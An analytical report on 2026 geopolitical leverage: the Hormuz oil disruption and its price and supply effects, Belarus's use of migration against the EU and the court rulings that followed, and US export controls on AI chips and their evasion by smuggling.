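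Most tankers that attempt the crossing now get through. The Washington Institute for Near East Policy recorded 18 strikes on crude tankers in November, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). The tracking firm Vortexa counted more than 26 tankers a day for most of that month, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026). At that rate, about 780 would cross in thirty days, which suggests a strike risk of very roughly 2 percent per crossing. Even this risk kept freight and insurance costs near their wartime highs. In September, shipping a barrel from Saudi Arabia to Rotterdam cost more than $35, against about $2 in 2025, according to the bank ING's figures in EconoTimes' *Brent Tops $111 Amid Middle East Supply Risks; Tanker Costs Climb* (2026).

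### Stocks, pipelines and other suppliers

IEA members that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports, a rule that dates from the Arab oil embargo of the 1970s. Within two weeks of the outbreak of war, the members agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever and the equivalent of 20 days of normal flow through the strait. But oil leaves storage slowly, so a country with large stocks can still run short each day. In May the release supplied 2.5 million barrels a day, about a seventh of the missing flow. At that rate, 400 million barrels would last 160 days.

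The timing of the war helped importers because oil supply had exceeded demand for a year. In February the IEA expected a surplus of 3.7 million barrels a day for 2026, but after the war began, world stocks fell by an average of 3.8 million barrels a day.

Two exporters had pipelines that avoid the strait. Saudi Arabia piped more crude to Yanbu on the Red Sea, where exports rose from 2 million to over 5 million barrels a day by early June. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) could export 1.8 million barrels a day from Fujairah, outside the strait. Kuwait and Qatar have no such route. The Saudi route is also vulnerable because tankers bound for Asia normally leave the Red Sea through another narrow strait. Ammon News' *Oil settles up on renewed US-Iran hostilities* (2026) reported that traders feared in July that the fighting would close the Red Sea too.

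Buyers also turned to the Atlantic. American exports of crude and fuels reached a record 13.1 million barrels a day in May, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier, and Kazakhstan, Brazil and Venezuela produced more. Russia sold its oil at much higher prices. Together with lower consumption, these responses roughly account for the 17.3 million barrels a day that no longer came through the strait:

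| Source of the adjustment, spring 2026 | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Lower consumption than a year earlier | nearly 5 |
| Oil taken out of storage | 3.8 |
| Surplus that would have gone into storage | 3.7 |
| Extra Saudi exports through Yanbu | about 3 |
| Everything else, including Fujairah and new suppliers | about 2 |

The IEA's figures cover slightly different periods and use different baselines, so the last row is only the remainder after subtracting the others. But new supply from outside the Gulf clearly made up less of the shortfall than stocks and lower consumption did.

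### Refineries, subsidies and rationing

Airlines can't use crude oil until it is refined into jet fuel, and the Middle East was the largest exporter of jet fuel in 2025. European refiners turned a record share of each barrel into jet fuel, American refiners produced record amounts, and West African exports nearly doubled, mainly because of Nigeria's Dangote refinery. The extra supply prevented the worst shortages in Europe but could not replace all the lost fuel. In September the Gulf exported over 75 percent of its pre-war volume of crude but less than half its pre-war volume of refined products, according to IEA figures in EconoTimes' *Brent Trades Near Five-Month High as Gulf Refined-Product Shipments Lag* (2026). Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reported that in November the IEA was still counting on faster releases of emergency diesel to fill the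 gap.

Many governments also held down prices at the pump. A price cap alone makes shortages worse, because importers lose money on every cargo and stop ordering. If the government pays the difference, the fuel keeps coming, but drivers have less reason to use less of it, and people in other countries must cut back more. Suppose consumption falls by 0.05 percent for each 1 percent rise in price. Then:

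price rise needed = fall in supply / (0.05 × share of consumption exposed to the price)

If supply falls by 5 percent and everyone faces the world price, that price must rise by 100 percent to reduce consumption to match. If governments shield half of all consumption, the price must rise by 200 percent, because the unshielded half has to absorb the whole reduction. Subsidies in rich countries therefore shift part of the shortage to countries that can't afford subsidies.

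Rationing lets a government choose who bears a shortage. India imports about 60 percent of its cooking gas, and most of that came through the strait. In March the government ordered refineries to make more cooking gas and gave households priority over restaurants and factories. Many restaurants shortened their menus or closed. A higher price would also have reduced gas use, but much of the reduction would have come from the poorest households.

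### China, Japan and Pakistan

China had spent months buying more oil than it needed and storing the surplus. Between February and May it cut its crude imports by 40 percent, or 4.6 million barrels a day, by using stored oil and consuming less. The cut freed more oil for other buyers than the entire IEA release was supplying in May. But in March China told its refiners to suspend exports of petrol and diesel, which protected Chinese drivers at the expense of Asian neighbours that normally bought the fuel.

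Japan bought over 90 percent of its crude from the Middle East, which made it one of the most exposed rich countries, but it held enough oil for about 250 days of consumption. The government released some of these reserves in March and subsidised petrol to keep it near 170 yen a litre. Japanese refiners could also outbid most other Asian buyers for American cargoes. In Keohane and Nye's terms, Japan was highly sensitive to the closure but much less vulnerable to it.

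Pakistan had no state oil reserve, and its fuel companies held less than a month's supply. In March the government raised the price of petrol by about a fifth, closed schools for two weeks and put public offices on a four-day week. Shielding consumers completely from a $50 rise in the price of a barrel would have cost about $9 billion a year at 500,000 barrels a day, more than the $7 billion the IMF agreed in 2024 to lend Pakistan over three years. Pakistan had good relations with Iran, which agreed to let some Pakistani-flagged ships through. India also negotiated passage for some of its gas carriers. These deals brought in fuel, but Iran decided how many ships could pass.

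Harvey and McCartney (2026) reported in *Tanker Markets Break Loose as Physical Barrels Vanish from Global Trade* that refiners and traders across Asia and Europe were competing for the same cargoes by mid-March. Pakistan had lost such a contest in 2022, when Europe was replacing Russian gas and suppliers skipped deliveries promised to Pakistan while European buyers were paying far more. It is harder to trace who lost which cargo in 2026. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) found that oil consumption fell most in Asia and named high prices, scarce fuel and government measures as causes, according to BIC Magazine's *EIA expects a drop in global oil demand* (2026). But its total doesn't separate Chinese commuters who switched to electric cars from Pakistani farmers who couldn't get diesel.

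According to the IEA's November figures, world oil demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third. The agency expects it to be 2.7 million lower in the fourth.

### Force, the June deal and the return of attacks

Few importers had a navy that could try to reopen the strait. The United States did, although its war had led to the closure. A Reuters column that BOE Report carried in March predicted that insurers and shipowners would stay cautious even with naval escorts, and so far they have. By December American forces were patrolling a narrow corridor off Oman through which ships were crossing the strait, and Iran was still hitting some of those ships. American forces were also blockading Iran's crude exports, which had mostly gone to China.

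Diplomacy briefly worked better than force. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the conflict and reopen the strait, and on 2 July Brent crude fell as low as $69 a barrel (Oil & Gas Journal, *EIA raises third-quarter Brent forecast to $85/bbl on Strait of Hormuz disruptions*). Then attacks on tankers resumed, and by mid-July the United States had bombed Iranian military sites six nights in a row. In early September both sides struck tankers in the largest wave of attacks on shipping since the war began (Somasekhar, *Brent crude oil rises above $100 a barrel*, 2026). On 6 October only seven ships carrying commodities crossed the strait, the fewest since July (The National, *Hormuz traffic hits lowest level in two months as tanker attacks surge*, 2026).

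Estimates of the current flow differ widely because many ships switch off their transponders to avoid attack. In early December, trackers could see about eight crossings a day, 6 percent of the pre-war level of 138. The oil analyst Rory Johnston estimated that 10 to 12 million barrels a day were getting through, at least half the normal flow. His estimate is more plausible than the visible count, since Vortexa counted three times as many tankers as the visible crossings would allow, and the UAE has shipped oil along the Omani coast with transponders off since April. It is hard to tell how much of this recovery came from American patrols and how much from concealment.

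Reports of the highest oil price also differ, mainly because some use futures prices and others use physical, or "spot", prices. Futures are contracts for oil to be delivered in a later month. Spot prices are for cargoes available soon, and they rise more than futures prices when refiners need oil immediately.

| Brent price | High in 2026 | When |
|---|---|---|
| Futures, daily settlement | $118.35 | 31 March |
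| Spot, monthly average | $124 | October |
| Spot, single day | At least $144 | Early April |

The futures price comes from Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 13.63% This Month* (2026) and the monthly average from the November edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). In June the IEA called $144 an all-time high, but the October average was about $7 above April's, so the daily price may have gone higher in October. Futures never reached their 2008 record of $146.08, and they settled at $94.79 on 1 December.

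The spot price was high in October even though world supply exceeded demand that month for the first time since the war began, and stocks rose by 52 million barrels. The EIA points to attacks on tankers, which made ships scarce and expensive. A refinery in Asia could therefore be short of oil while storage tanks elsewhere were filling.

### Fees or tolls

Iran also tried to make money from the strait. In June it said it would charge ships for keeping them safe, but denied that this was a toll, according to Egypt Independent's *Iran says it's looking to impose service fees, not tolls* (2026). The distinction matters because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids states to charge foreign ships merely for passing through their waters, but allows charges for specific services. Iran signed the convention but never ratified it, and its argument is weak in any case because Iran itself was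 the main threat to the ships it offered to protect.

Some owners seem to have paid. *Ships paying up to $2 million under new maritime services plan* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reported that some settled in goods, services or cryptocurrency. Iran has an interest in making its scheme look established, so the report may be unreliable. For a tanker carrying two million barrels, $2 million is $1 a barrel, far less than the extra cost of freight. If Iran charged that rate on all the oil that normally passes through the strait, it would collect about $7 billion a year. But a shipping company that pays a sanctioned Iranian body risks American secondary sanctions.

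Oman, across the strait from Iran, told European officials in June that the pre-war arrangement would not return and that ships might have to pay to pass, according to gCaptain's *Oman Tells Allies Ships Going Through Hormuz May Have to Pay* (2026). Iran and Oman then advanced a payment plan over American objections. A settlement still looks distant. EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026) reported that President Trump said at the start of December that Washington no longer needed an agreement with Tehran.

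The longer the danger lasts, the more exporters and importers will spend to avoid the strait. The UAE expects to open new pipeline capacity in 2027. In an IEA scenario in which serious risks to shipping persist, the need for oil shipped through the strait falls to 8.5 million barrels a day in 2030 and below 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). The scenario is not a forecast, and it requires years of investment. Until then, Kuwait and other exporters without a way around the strait have the strongest reason to accept a fee.

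## Migration used as pressure: Belarus and the European Union

In 2021 Belarus put pressure on the European Union by helping people travel to its external borders. The Belarusian government let people from Iraq, Syria, Afghanistan and elsewhere fly to Minsk and go on to the borders of Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. The three EU governments wanted to decide who came in, but their own laws and treaties required them to hear anyone who asked for asylum. They kept most of their control over entry, largely by refusing to hear many of those requests.

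Many of the travellers were Iraqi Kurds who left because they had no work, had gone months without wages or feared political violence. Others had fled the war in Syria or the Taliban's return to power in Afghanistan. Travellers often sold property or borrowed money to pay an agent several thousand dollars for a visa, a flight and a few nights in a Minsk hotel.

### How a movement of people can win concessions

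Greenhill's *Weapons of Mass Migration* calls this kind of pressure coercive engineered migration, which means deliberately creating or steering a movement of people across a border to get political, military or economic concessions from another state. Threatening such a movement can be enough to apply this pressure. In 1972, while trying to stop Britain from cutting military aid to Uganda, Idi Amin announced that he would expel most of the country's Asians, about 50,000 of whom held British passports, and gave Britain ninety days to change its mind. Britain did not give way, and took in more than 27,000 people.

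The pressure works in two ways. The first is by overloading the target's services. If a country can decide 500 asylum claims a week and 2,000 people arrive each week, the backlog grows by 1,500 a week. After ten weeks, 15,000 people are waiting for a decision and need somewhere to live.

The other way to apply pressure needs far fewer people. Democracies have promised to protect refugees, but some of their voters don't want to bear the burden. A government must then either anger those voters by admitting the new arrivals or publicly break its promise by turning them away. Greenhill calls the damage from this gap between words and actions "hypocrisy costs". In the mid-1980s East Germany let people from South and Southeast Asia fly in and cross to the West. Greenhill told E-International Relations (2023) that a Western observer noticed how West Germans' angry reactions let others portray their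 country as racist and in breach of its own constitution. A government in this position may decide that a concession is the least damaging option.

Greenhill counted at least 56 attempts to use migration as pressure between 1951, the year of the UN Refugee Convention, and 2006, plus eight unclear cases. That is about one a year, which makes such attempts more common than civil wars. The groups involved ranged from several thousand people to 10 million. A case counts as a success if the coercer achieved most or all of its known aims, a partial success if it achieved a significant part of them, and a failure if it achieved little or got what it wanted for unrelated reasons. By this measure, coercers achieved nearly everything they wanted in 57 percent of cases and at least some of it in almost three-quarters. Hufbauer and his colleagues counted only about a third of economic sanctions as successes,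 although they used a different scale.

These rates are probably too high. If a minister hints that border guards may let migrants cross and the other government ignores the hint, nobody moves and there may be no record of the attempt. A success rate of 57 percent means about 32 of the 56 cases, and adding 20 unrecorded failures would lower it to 32 of 76, or 42 percent. Some successes also go unrecorded, because a government that gives in quietly has no reason to announce it, but a crisis that ends in a public deal is much easier to find than a failed threat. Greenhill has since found dozens more cases, including older ones that her first count missed. She also accepts that coercers may succeed often because they choose only targets they think are vulnerable. *Coercive engineered migrations and environmental stress* (*Journal of Peace Research*, 2025) likewise notes that success is more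 likely against states with unrest at home.

### Belarus opens a route

The EU imposed sanctions on Belarus after President Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in the disputed election of August 2020. In May 2021 his government forced a Ryanair flight to land in Minsk and arrested a journalist on board. The EU closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines and prepared wider sanctions. Lukashenko indicated that Belarus would no longer stop migrants on their way west, and in June his government suspended its readmission agreement with the EU, according to Pozirk's *Belarus-EU crossings decline, but patterns point to Minsk's involvement* (2026). Under that agreement, Belarus had taken back people who entered the EU from its territory.

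According to JusticeInfo's *When migrants are weaponized, what can international law do*, Lithuania and EU institutions say that Belarus made visas easier to get, added flights, and arranged accommodation and transport to the border. In a complaint to the International Court of Justice, Lithuania also accuses Belarusian security services of escorting people to its border and forcing them across. Belarus denies organising the movement.

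Lithuania caught more than 4,000 people crossing from Belarus in 2021, compared with 81 in 2020. In August it began turning people back, and Latvia declared a state of emergency. Poland declared one in September and barred journalists and aid workers from the border zone. All three countries sent soldiers to the border. In November, Belarusian forces led a crowd of several thousand to the Polish crossing at Kuźnica, where Polish police later used water cannon. Belarusian guards often stopped people from going back to Minsk, so some spent weeks in the forest with armed guards on either side, and several died of cold.

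It is uncertain whether Lukashenko expected concessions. Greenhill thinks he wanted, at a minimum, to punish the EU for its criticism and sanctions and to embarrass its members. He succeeded at that. If he also wanted the sanctions lifted, he failed. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, telephoned him twice, but the EU added more sanctions in December.

### Stopping the flights

Iraqis and Syrians could reach Belarus in large numbers only by air, and only a few airlines flew there from the Middle East. Most of these airlines relied on Europe for needs such as landing rights, leased aircraft or spare parts. The EU therefore had more influence over the departure airports than over the Belarusian guards who met people on arrival.

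European officials first put pressure on Iraq, which suspended direct flights to Minsk in August 2021. People then travelled through Istanbul, Dubai and Damascus. In November the EU changed its rules to allow sanctions on companies that helped organise the crossings. Like American secondary sanctions, this forced carriers to weigh the Minsk route against their European business. On 12 November Turkey barred Iraqis, Syrians and Yemenis from buying tickets to Minsk, and the Syrian airline Cham Wings suspended its flights there the next day. Iraq also began flying its citizens home from Belarus and had returned about 4,000 by the end of the year.

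Polish guards recorded about 17,000 attempted crossings in October and 1,700 in December. Closing the flights to Belarus contributed to the fall, as did winter and the soldiers at the border. The flights were the only part of the route where Europe could stop people before they were trapped in the forest. Closing them took days, while Poland needed until the following summer to finish its border barrier.

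Threatening airlines with lost business had limits. From 2022 many travellers, including more people from Africa, flew to Moscow on Russian visas and went on to Belarus by road. The EU had already banned Russian airlines because of the war in Ukraine, so it had little left to threaten them with.

### Fences, deaths and a sudden shift to Latvia

Poland spent about 1.6 billion zloty (€350 million) on a 186-kilometre steel barrier, and Lithuania set aside €152 million for a fence about 500 kilometres long. In late 2024 the European Commission promised a further €170 million for surveillance and equipment in countries that border Russia or Belarus. These sums exclude the cost of keeping thousands of soldiers at the border for years.

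Aid groups had recorded more than 80 migrant deaths in the border area by the end of 2024, mostly from cold, drowning and exhaustion. The real number is probably higher, since much of the border runs through forest and swamp that outsiders can't enter. A Polish soldier also died in June 2024 after someone stabbed him through the barrier. In November 2026 Belarusian guards found the body of a foreign woman near the Latvian border.

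| Period | Attempted crossings from Belarus recorded by Poland |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 40,000 |
| 2022 | about 16,000 |
| 2023 | about 26,000 |
| 2024 | about 30,000 |
| 2025, to mid-September | over 25,000 |
| 2026, to 19 November | 482 |

Pozirk counted about 15,500 attempts to cross from Belarus into the European Union in 2026 up to 19 November, roughly a third of the previous year's level. Latvia had 13,020 of them, Lithuania 1,986 and Poland 482. A person whom guards turn back ten times may be counted ten times. Charter'97 reported that on 26 November Poland recorded its first attempt in 36 days.

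The Polish government can point to its barrier, which only one migrant got through in the first eight and a half months of 2026, against 1,529 breaches a year earlier, according to UNN's *В Польше резко сократилось количество попыток нелегального пересечения границы с Беларусью* (2026). But attempts had continued after the barrier went up in 2022 and after Poland suspended asylum claims at the border in March 2025. 15min's *Pirmąjį pusmetį smarkiai sumažėjo bandymų neteisėtai kirsti Lenkijos sieną iš Baltarusijos* (2026) reports just over 15,500 attempts in the first half of 2025, so Poland must have recorded roughly another 9,500 in the next ten weeks.

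Pozirk notes that the migration route moved from Poland to Latvia when Belarus's relations with Latvia were at a low point and Minsk had some contact with Warsaw. This suggests that Belarusian authorities, or groups close to them, were choosing the route. Smugglers may also have moved to an easier border after Poland improved its patrols and electronic surveillance. But a fall of 98 percent is hard to explain by deterrence alone, because three years of fences and soldiers had not produced one. If Belarus did redirect migrants, the quiet on Poland's border depends partly on decisions in Minsk.

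### Paying Turkey and threatening Colombia

Turkey had a much stronger position than Belarus because it hosted about 2.7 million Syrians in early 2016. About 857,000 people had crossed from Turkey to Greece by sea in 2015. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told EU leaders that he could let refugees leave for Greece and Bulgaria at any time. In March 2016 Turkey agreed to stop the boats and take back people who reached the Greek islands. The EU promised up to €6 billion for refugees in Turkey, and said it would resettle one Syrian from Turkey for each one Greece sent back. It also offered visa-free travel for Turkish citizens, which they still don't have.

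Sea arrivals fell to about 30,000 in 2017, although Balkan countries had also closed the route north. The €6 billion was about €2,200 for each Syrian in Turkey. Much of it paid for schools, health care and cash allowances through aid organisations, so it helped refugees as well as Turkey's budget.

It also left the EU dependent on Turkish police. In *Dr. Kelly Greenhill on the Weaponization of Migration* (Nahabedian, 2025), Greenhill warns that a state paid to hold migrants can ask for more by threatening to let them go. In February 2020, after an air strike in Syria killed more than 30 Turkish soldiers, Turkey announced that it would no longer stop people leaving for Europe. Thousands went to the Greek land border, some on buses that Turkish authorities provided. Greece used tear gas and suspended asylum applications for a month, and the EU promised Greece up to €700 million. Turkey cleared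 the border camp in late March as the pandemic spread. It had not won European support for its campaign in Syria, but in 2021 EU leaders backed another €3 billion for refugees in Turkey.

In January 2025 the United States used the threat of tariffs to make Colombia accept deportees. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, had refused to let two American military planes carrying deported Colombians land, and asked for dignified treatment of the deportees, some of whom were in handcuffs. President Trump threatened a 25 percent tariff on Colombian goods, which would double after a week, along with visa bans and financial sanctions. Petro announced tariffs of his own but gave way that night. The United States bought more than a quarter of Colombia's exports, while Colombia supplied about half a percent of American imports, the kind of lopsided trade that Hirschman had described.

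The White House said that Colombia had accepted deportation flights without restriction, including on military aircraft. Petro did gain some say over how people travelled, because Colombia sent its own air force planes to collect the first groups. He kept the legal right to refuse a landing, but Colombia was unwilling to accept the consequences of using it.

### Instrumentalisation in European law

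EU law now has a term for what Belarus did, "instrumentalisation". The crisis regulation of 2024, which began to apply in mid-2026, defines it as a foreign state or hostile group encouraging or facilitating the movement of people to the EU's borders in order to destabilise the EU or a member state. The movement must also be liable to put essential state functions, such as public order or national security, at risk. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, can then allow a country to take up to four weeks to register asylum claims and to handle all of them at the border, though the country must still hear them.

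Since March 2025, Poland's government has been able to suspend the right to apply for asylum at the Belarusian border for 60 days at a time, and parliament has repeatedly approved extensions. The law exempts children travelling alone, pregnant women, people who need special care because of their age or health, anyone at real risk of serious harm in Belarus, and Belarusians themselves. But at the Terespol crossing, even exempt people could avoid being sent back only by getting an emergency court order, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Access to the territory and push backs*.

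Such orders often come from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 3 of the convention bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception, and the court has long held that this also forbids sending people to places where they face a real risk of such treatment. Statewatch's *Polish and Hungarian pushbacks violated human rights, court rules* describes a case about three Syrians whom Poland had returned to Belarus, in which the court found breaches of Article 3 and of the ban on collective expulsion. The court had been more lenient towards Spain in 2020, when it found no unlawful collective expulsion of two men who had climbed the fence at Melilla with a large group instead of using an official crossing.

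On 24 November 2026 the court's Grand Chamber, whose judgments are final, decided three cases about returns to Belarus in 2021 and 2022.

| Respondent | People returned to Belarus | Did the return breach Article 3? | Damages for all breaches in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | An Afghan man whose removal the court had forbidden | Yes, unanimously | €25,000 |
| Latvia | Iraqi Kurdish children and close relatives with them | Yes, unanimously | €97,500 |
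| Latvia | Iraqi Kurdish adults without children | No, unanimously | |
| Lithuania | Four Cubans | No, by 11 votes to 6 | €60,000 |

The amounts come from Pozirk's *European court orders Poland, Latvia and Lithuania to compensate migrants over pushbacks* (2026). Lithuania had to pay because it held the Cubans in closed centres for six months without individual detention orders.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026) summarises the judges' new test for instrumentalised migration. Before sending people back, guards must look for those with evident vulnerabilities, such as age, illness or disability, and those with a specific reason to think that return would expose them to an immediate threat to life or serious ill-treatment. People in the second group must provide whatever evidence one could reasonably expect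 in the circumstances. Guards may return everyone else without checking whether Belarus would give them a proper asylum hearing, a check the court normally requires before a state sends an asylum seeker to a third country. The two groups closely resemble the exemptions in Poland's law.

The judges also held that Polish guards had acted only passively when they kept people from crossing the border outside official crossing points, which limited Poland's responsibility for anyone still on the other side. Four judges disagreed (Zaruchas, 2026, *A Passive Trap*). The ruling gives governments a reason to stop people at the fence, where they have fewer obligations to them than a few metres inside.

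The judgments do not settle whether Poland's suspension is legal under EU law. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice, a separate court in Luxembourg, ruled that Lithuania could not stop people from applying for asylum just because they had entered illegally, even during an emergency. The Commission said in December 2024 that border states could restrict asylum in exceptional cases, if the measures were necessary, proportionate and temporary. Poland has extended its suspension repeatedly, so the requirement that it be temporary is the hardest for Poland to meet.

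### Security and the duty to hear a claim

The governments argue that Belarus is using their own laws against them. If everyone a hostile state flies in has a right to enter and wait for a decision, that state can decide how many people its neighbours must house. Belarus also suspended readmission, which made it much harder to send home people whose claims fail. The Strasbourg judges largely accepted this argument and wrote that Belarus had tried to "exploit the Convention" (quoted in Heri, *On Instrumentalizing Migration*, 2026). Poland's deputy minister responsible for migration called the rulings a victory (Notes From Poland, *Poland, Lithuania and Latvia violated rights of migrants sent back to Belarus*, 2026).

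Human rights groups reply that Belarus's motives can't reduce what states owe to the people it exploits. Amnesty International's *Europe* (2026) objects that the new test gives an absolute protection only to people who are visibly vulnerable or can show an immediate risk. The Lithuanian case supports this objection. Lithuania repeatedly sent the four Cubans back in spring 2022, then recognised them as refugees in 2023. They were in danger in Cuba, but the new test mainly concerns danger in Belarus, so guards can apply it correctly and still turn away refugees. The court's reason for not asking about asylum in Belarus is also weak, because a state that uses people this way is especially unlikely to protect them.

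The EU's border agency, Frontex, recorded about 8,000 illegal crossings of the whole eastern land border in 2021, against about 68,000 on the central Mediterranean route. Jepifanova (2026), in *Migration Blackmail and Instrumentalisation as Justifications for Deterrence and Exclusion*, uses a similar comparison to argue that using migration as pressure often places no great burden on the target. But pushbacks and cancelled flights kept the 2021 figure down. Two full 180-seat planes a day could have brought about 130,000 people in a year. Poland could have housed that many, since it gave protection to about a million Ukrainians after February 2022. Lithuania has 2.8 million inhabitants, so the arrivals would have equalled almost 5 percent of its population, and it would have needed other EU countries to take most of them.

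Greenhill considers admitting migrants one of the surest ways to defeat this kind of pressure, because a threat to send them does not work on a country willing to take them. She adds that voters' view of a group matters far more than its size, and that coercers know this. Belarus sent people from the Middle East, Asia and Africa, whom Polish voters were much less willing to accept than Ukrainians. Greenhill also warns that politicians sometimes allege a foreign plot to justify restrictions they already wanted.

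## AI chips and models: who can cut off whom

European governments could close the route to Minsk because the airlines that flew it needed European aircraft, parts and landing rights. The United States has similar power over the companies that make AI chips, because nearly all of them use American machines and software. Since 2022 it has tried to keep the best chips from China because it fears China will use them to build stronger AI for military purposes. China wants an AI industry that no foreign government can stop. Most other countries make neither the chips nor the leading models, and want a reliable supply of both.

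### From a chip design to an answer on a screen

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and sends the plans to a factory, which builds the chip layer by layer on a silicon disc. Lithography machines project each layer's pattern with light. A data centre links thousands of finished chips, and an AI company uses them to train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers are good. Users then send the model requests over the internet. If the company publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download and run it.

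| Stage | Leading firms | Governments with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Huawei | United States; China |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands; United States, through American parts |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung; SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea; China; United States, through American tools |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; Alibaba, Huawei | The host country and the operator's home country |
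| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai | United States; China |
| Access over the internet | Model companies and cloud providers | The provider's home country; the user's own country, which can block the service |

Lithography has the fewest suppliers. The finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

line width = 0.3 × wavelength of the light / numerical aperture

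Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells chipmaking machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. These machines print lines about 12 nanometres wide, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and a numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects) of 0.33. Older machines print lines about 43 nanometres wide, using 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35. A Chinese factory can still make fine patterns by exposing each layer several times on an older machine, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

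### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

TSMC's main plants are in Taiwan, where ordinary American law does not apply. But the foreign direct product rule subjects some foreign goods to American export controls. A product can fall under the rule if it comes directly from American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment comes directly from them. Whether the rule applies also depends on what the product is and who will receive it.

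If a company in Shenzhen designs a sufficiently powerful AI chip and asks TSMC to make it, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it, because its production lines include American machines. This applies even though the designer, the factory and the buyer are all outside the United States. In 2020 the United States used a version of this rule to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, then one of its largest customers. TSMC complied because it could not run its plants for long without American equipment, spare parts and engineers. European banks had given up Iranian clients for much the same reason.

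### From the first controls to the rules of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. It added Macau a few months later, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original limits applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China chips with slower connections until the bureau closed that loophole in October 2023.

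Since then the main test has been total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

US export rules measure a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more generally need a US export licence. Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay below that threshold. The US government restricted it anyway in April 2025, then relented that summer, when it wanted Chinese rare earths.

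In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control where AI chips went worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them at all, and most other countries were limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over three years. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the plan. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also relaxed the rules on China, replacing a presumption against sales of the H200, a close relative of the H100, with case-by-case review.

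Chinese companies could not freely import the best chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 tightened policy again by requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100 chips, far fewer than in the clusters that train leading models. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

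The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the United States believes smugglers use these countries to supply China. It formally repeals most of the three-tier plan but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

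### What the controls slowed

China has far less computing capacity than the United States. Huawei makes China's best-known AI chips, but they are weaker than Nvidia's and it produces fewer of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply chip performance by volume and estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, measured Horinger's capacity from satellite images and public documents, and expect the campus to stay far behind until at least 2028.

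Export controls are a convincing explanation for Huawei's weaker chips, since Huawei lost access to TSMC and Chinese factories can't buy ASML's best machines. It is less certain that the controls explain China's smaller share of total computing capacity. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, but American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones without any controls.

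### What got through

Large numbers of restricted chips reached China despite export controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up there, over five times the AI power capacity of Horinger. Part of the evidence comes from customs records. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where a server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

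That mismatch alone proves little, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that China may buy. Prices are better evidence, because the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which is normal for AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. The 1.5-gigawatt total relies on private data, so it is less certain than the existence of the trade.

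Chinese companies rented even more computing power from foreign cloud providers, or soon would have. ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that they were using the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, and that before the November rule forecasters expected this to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

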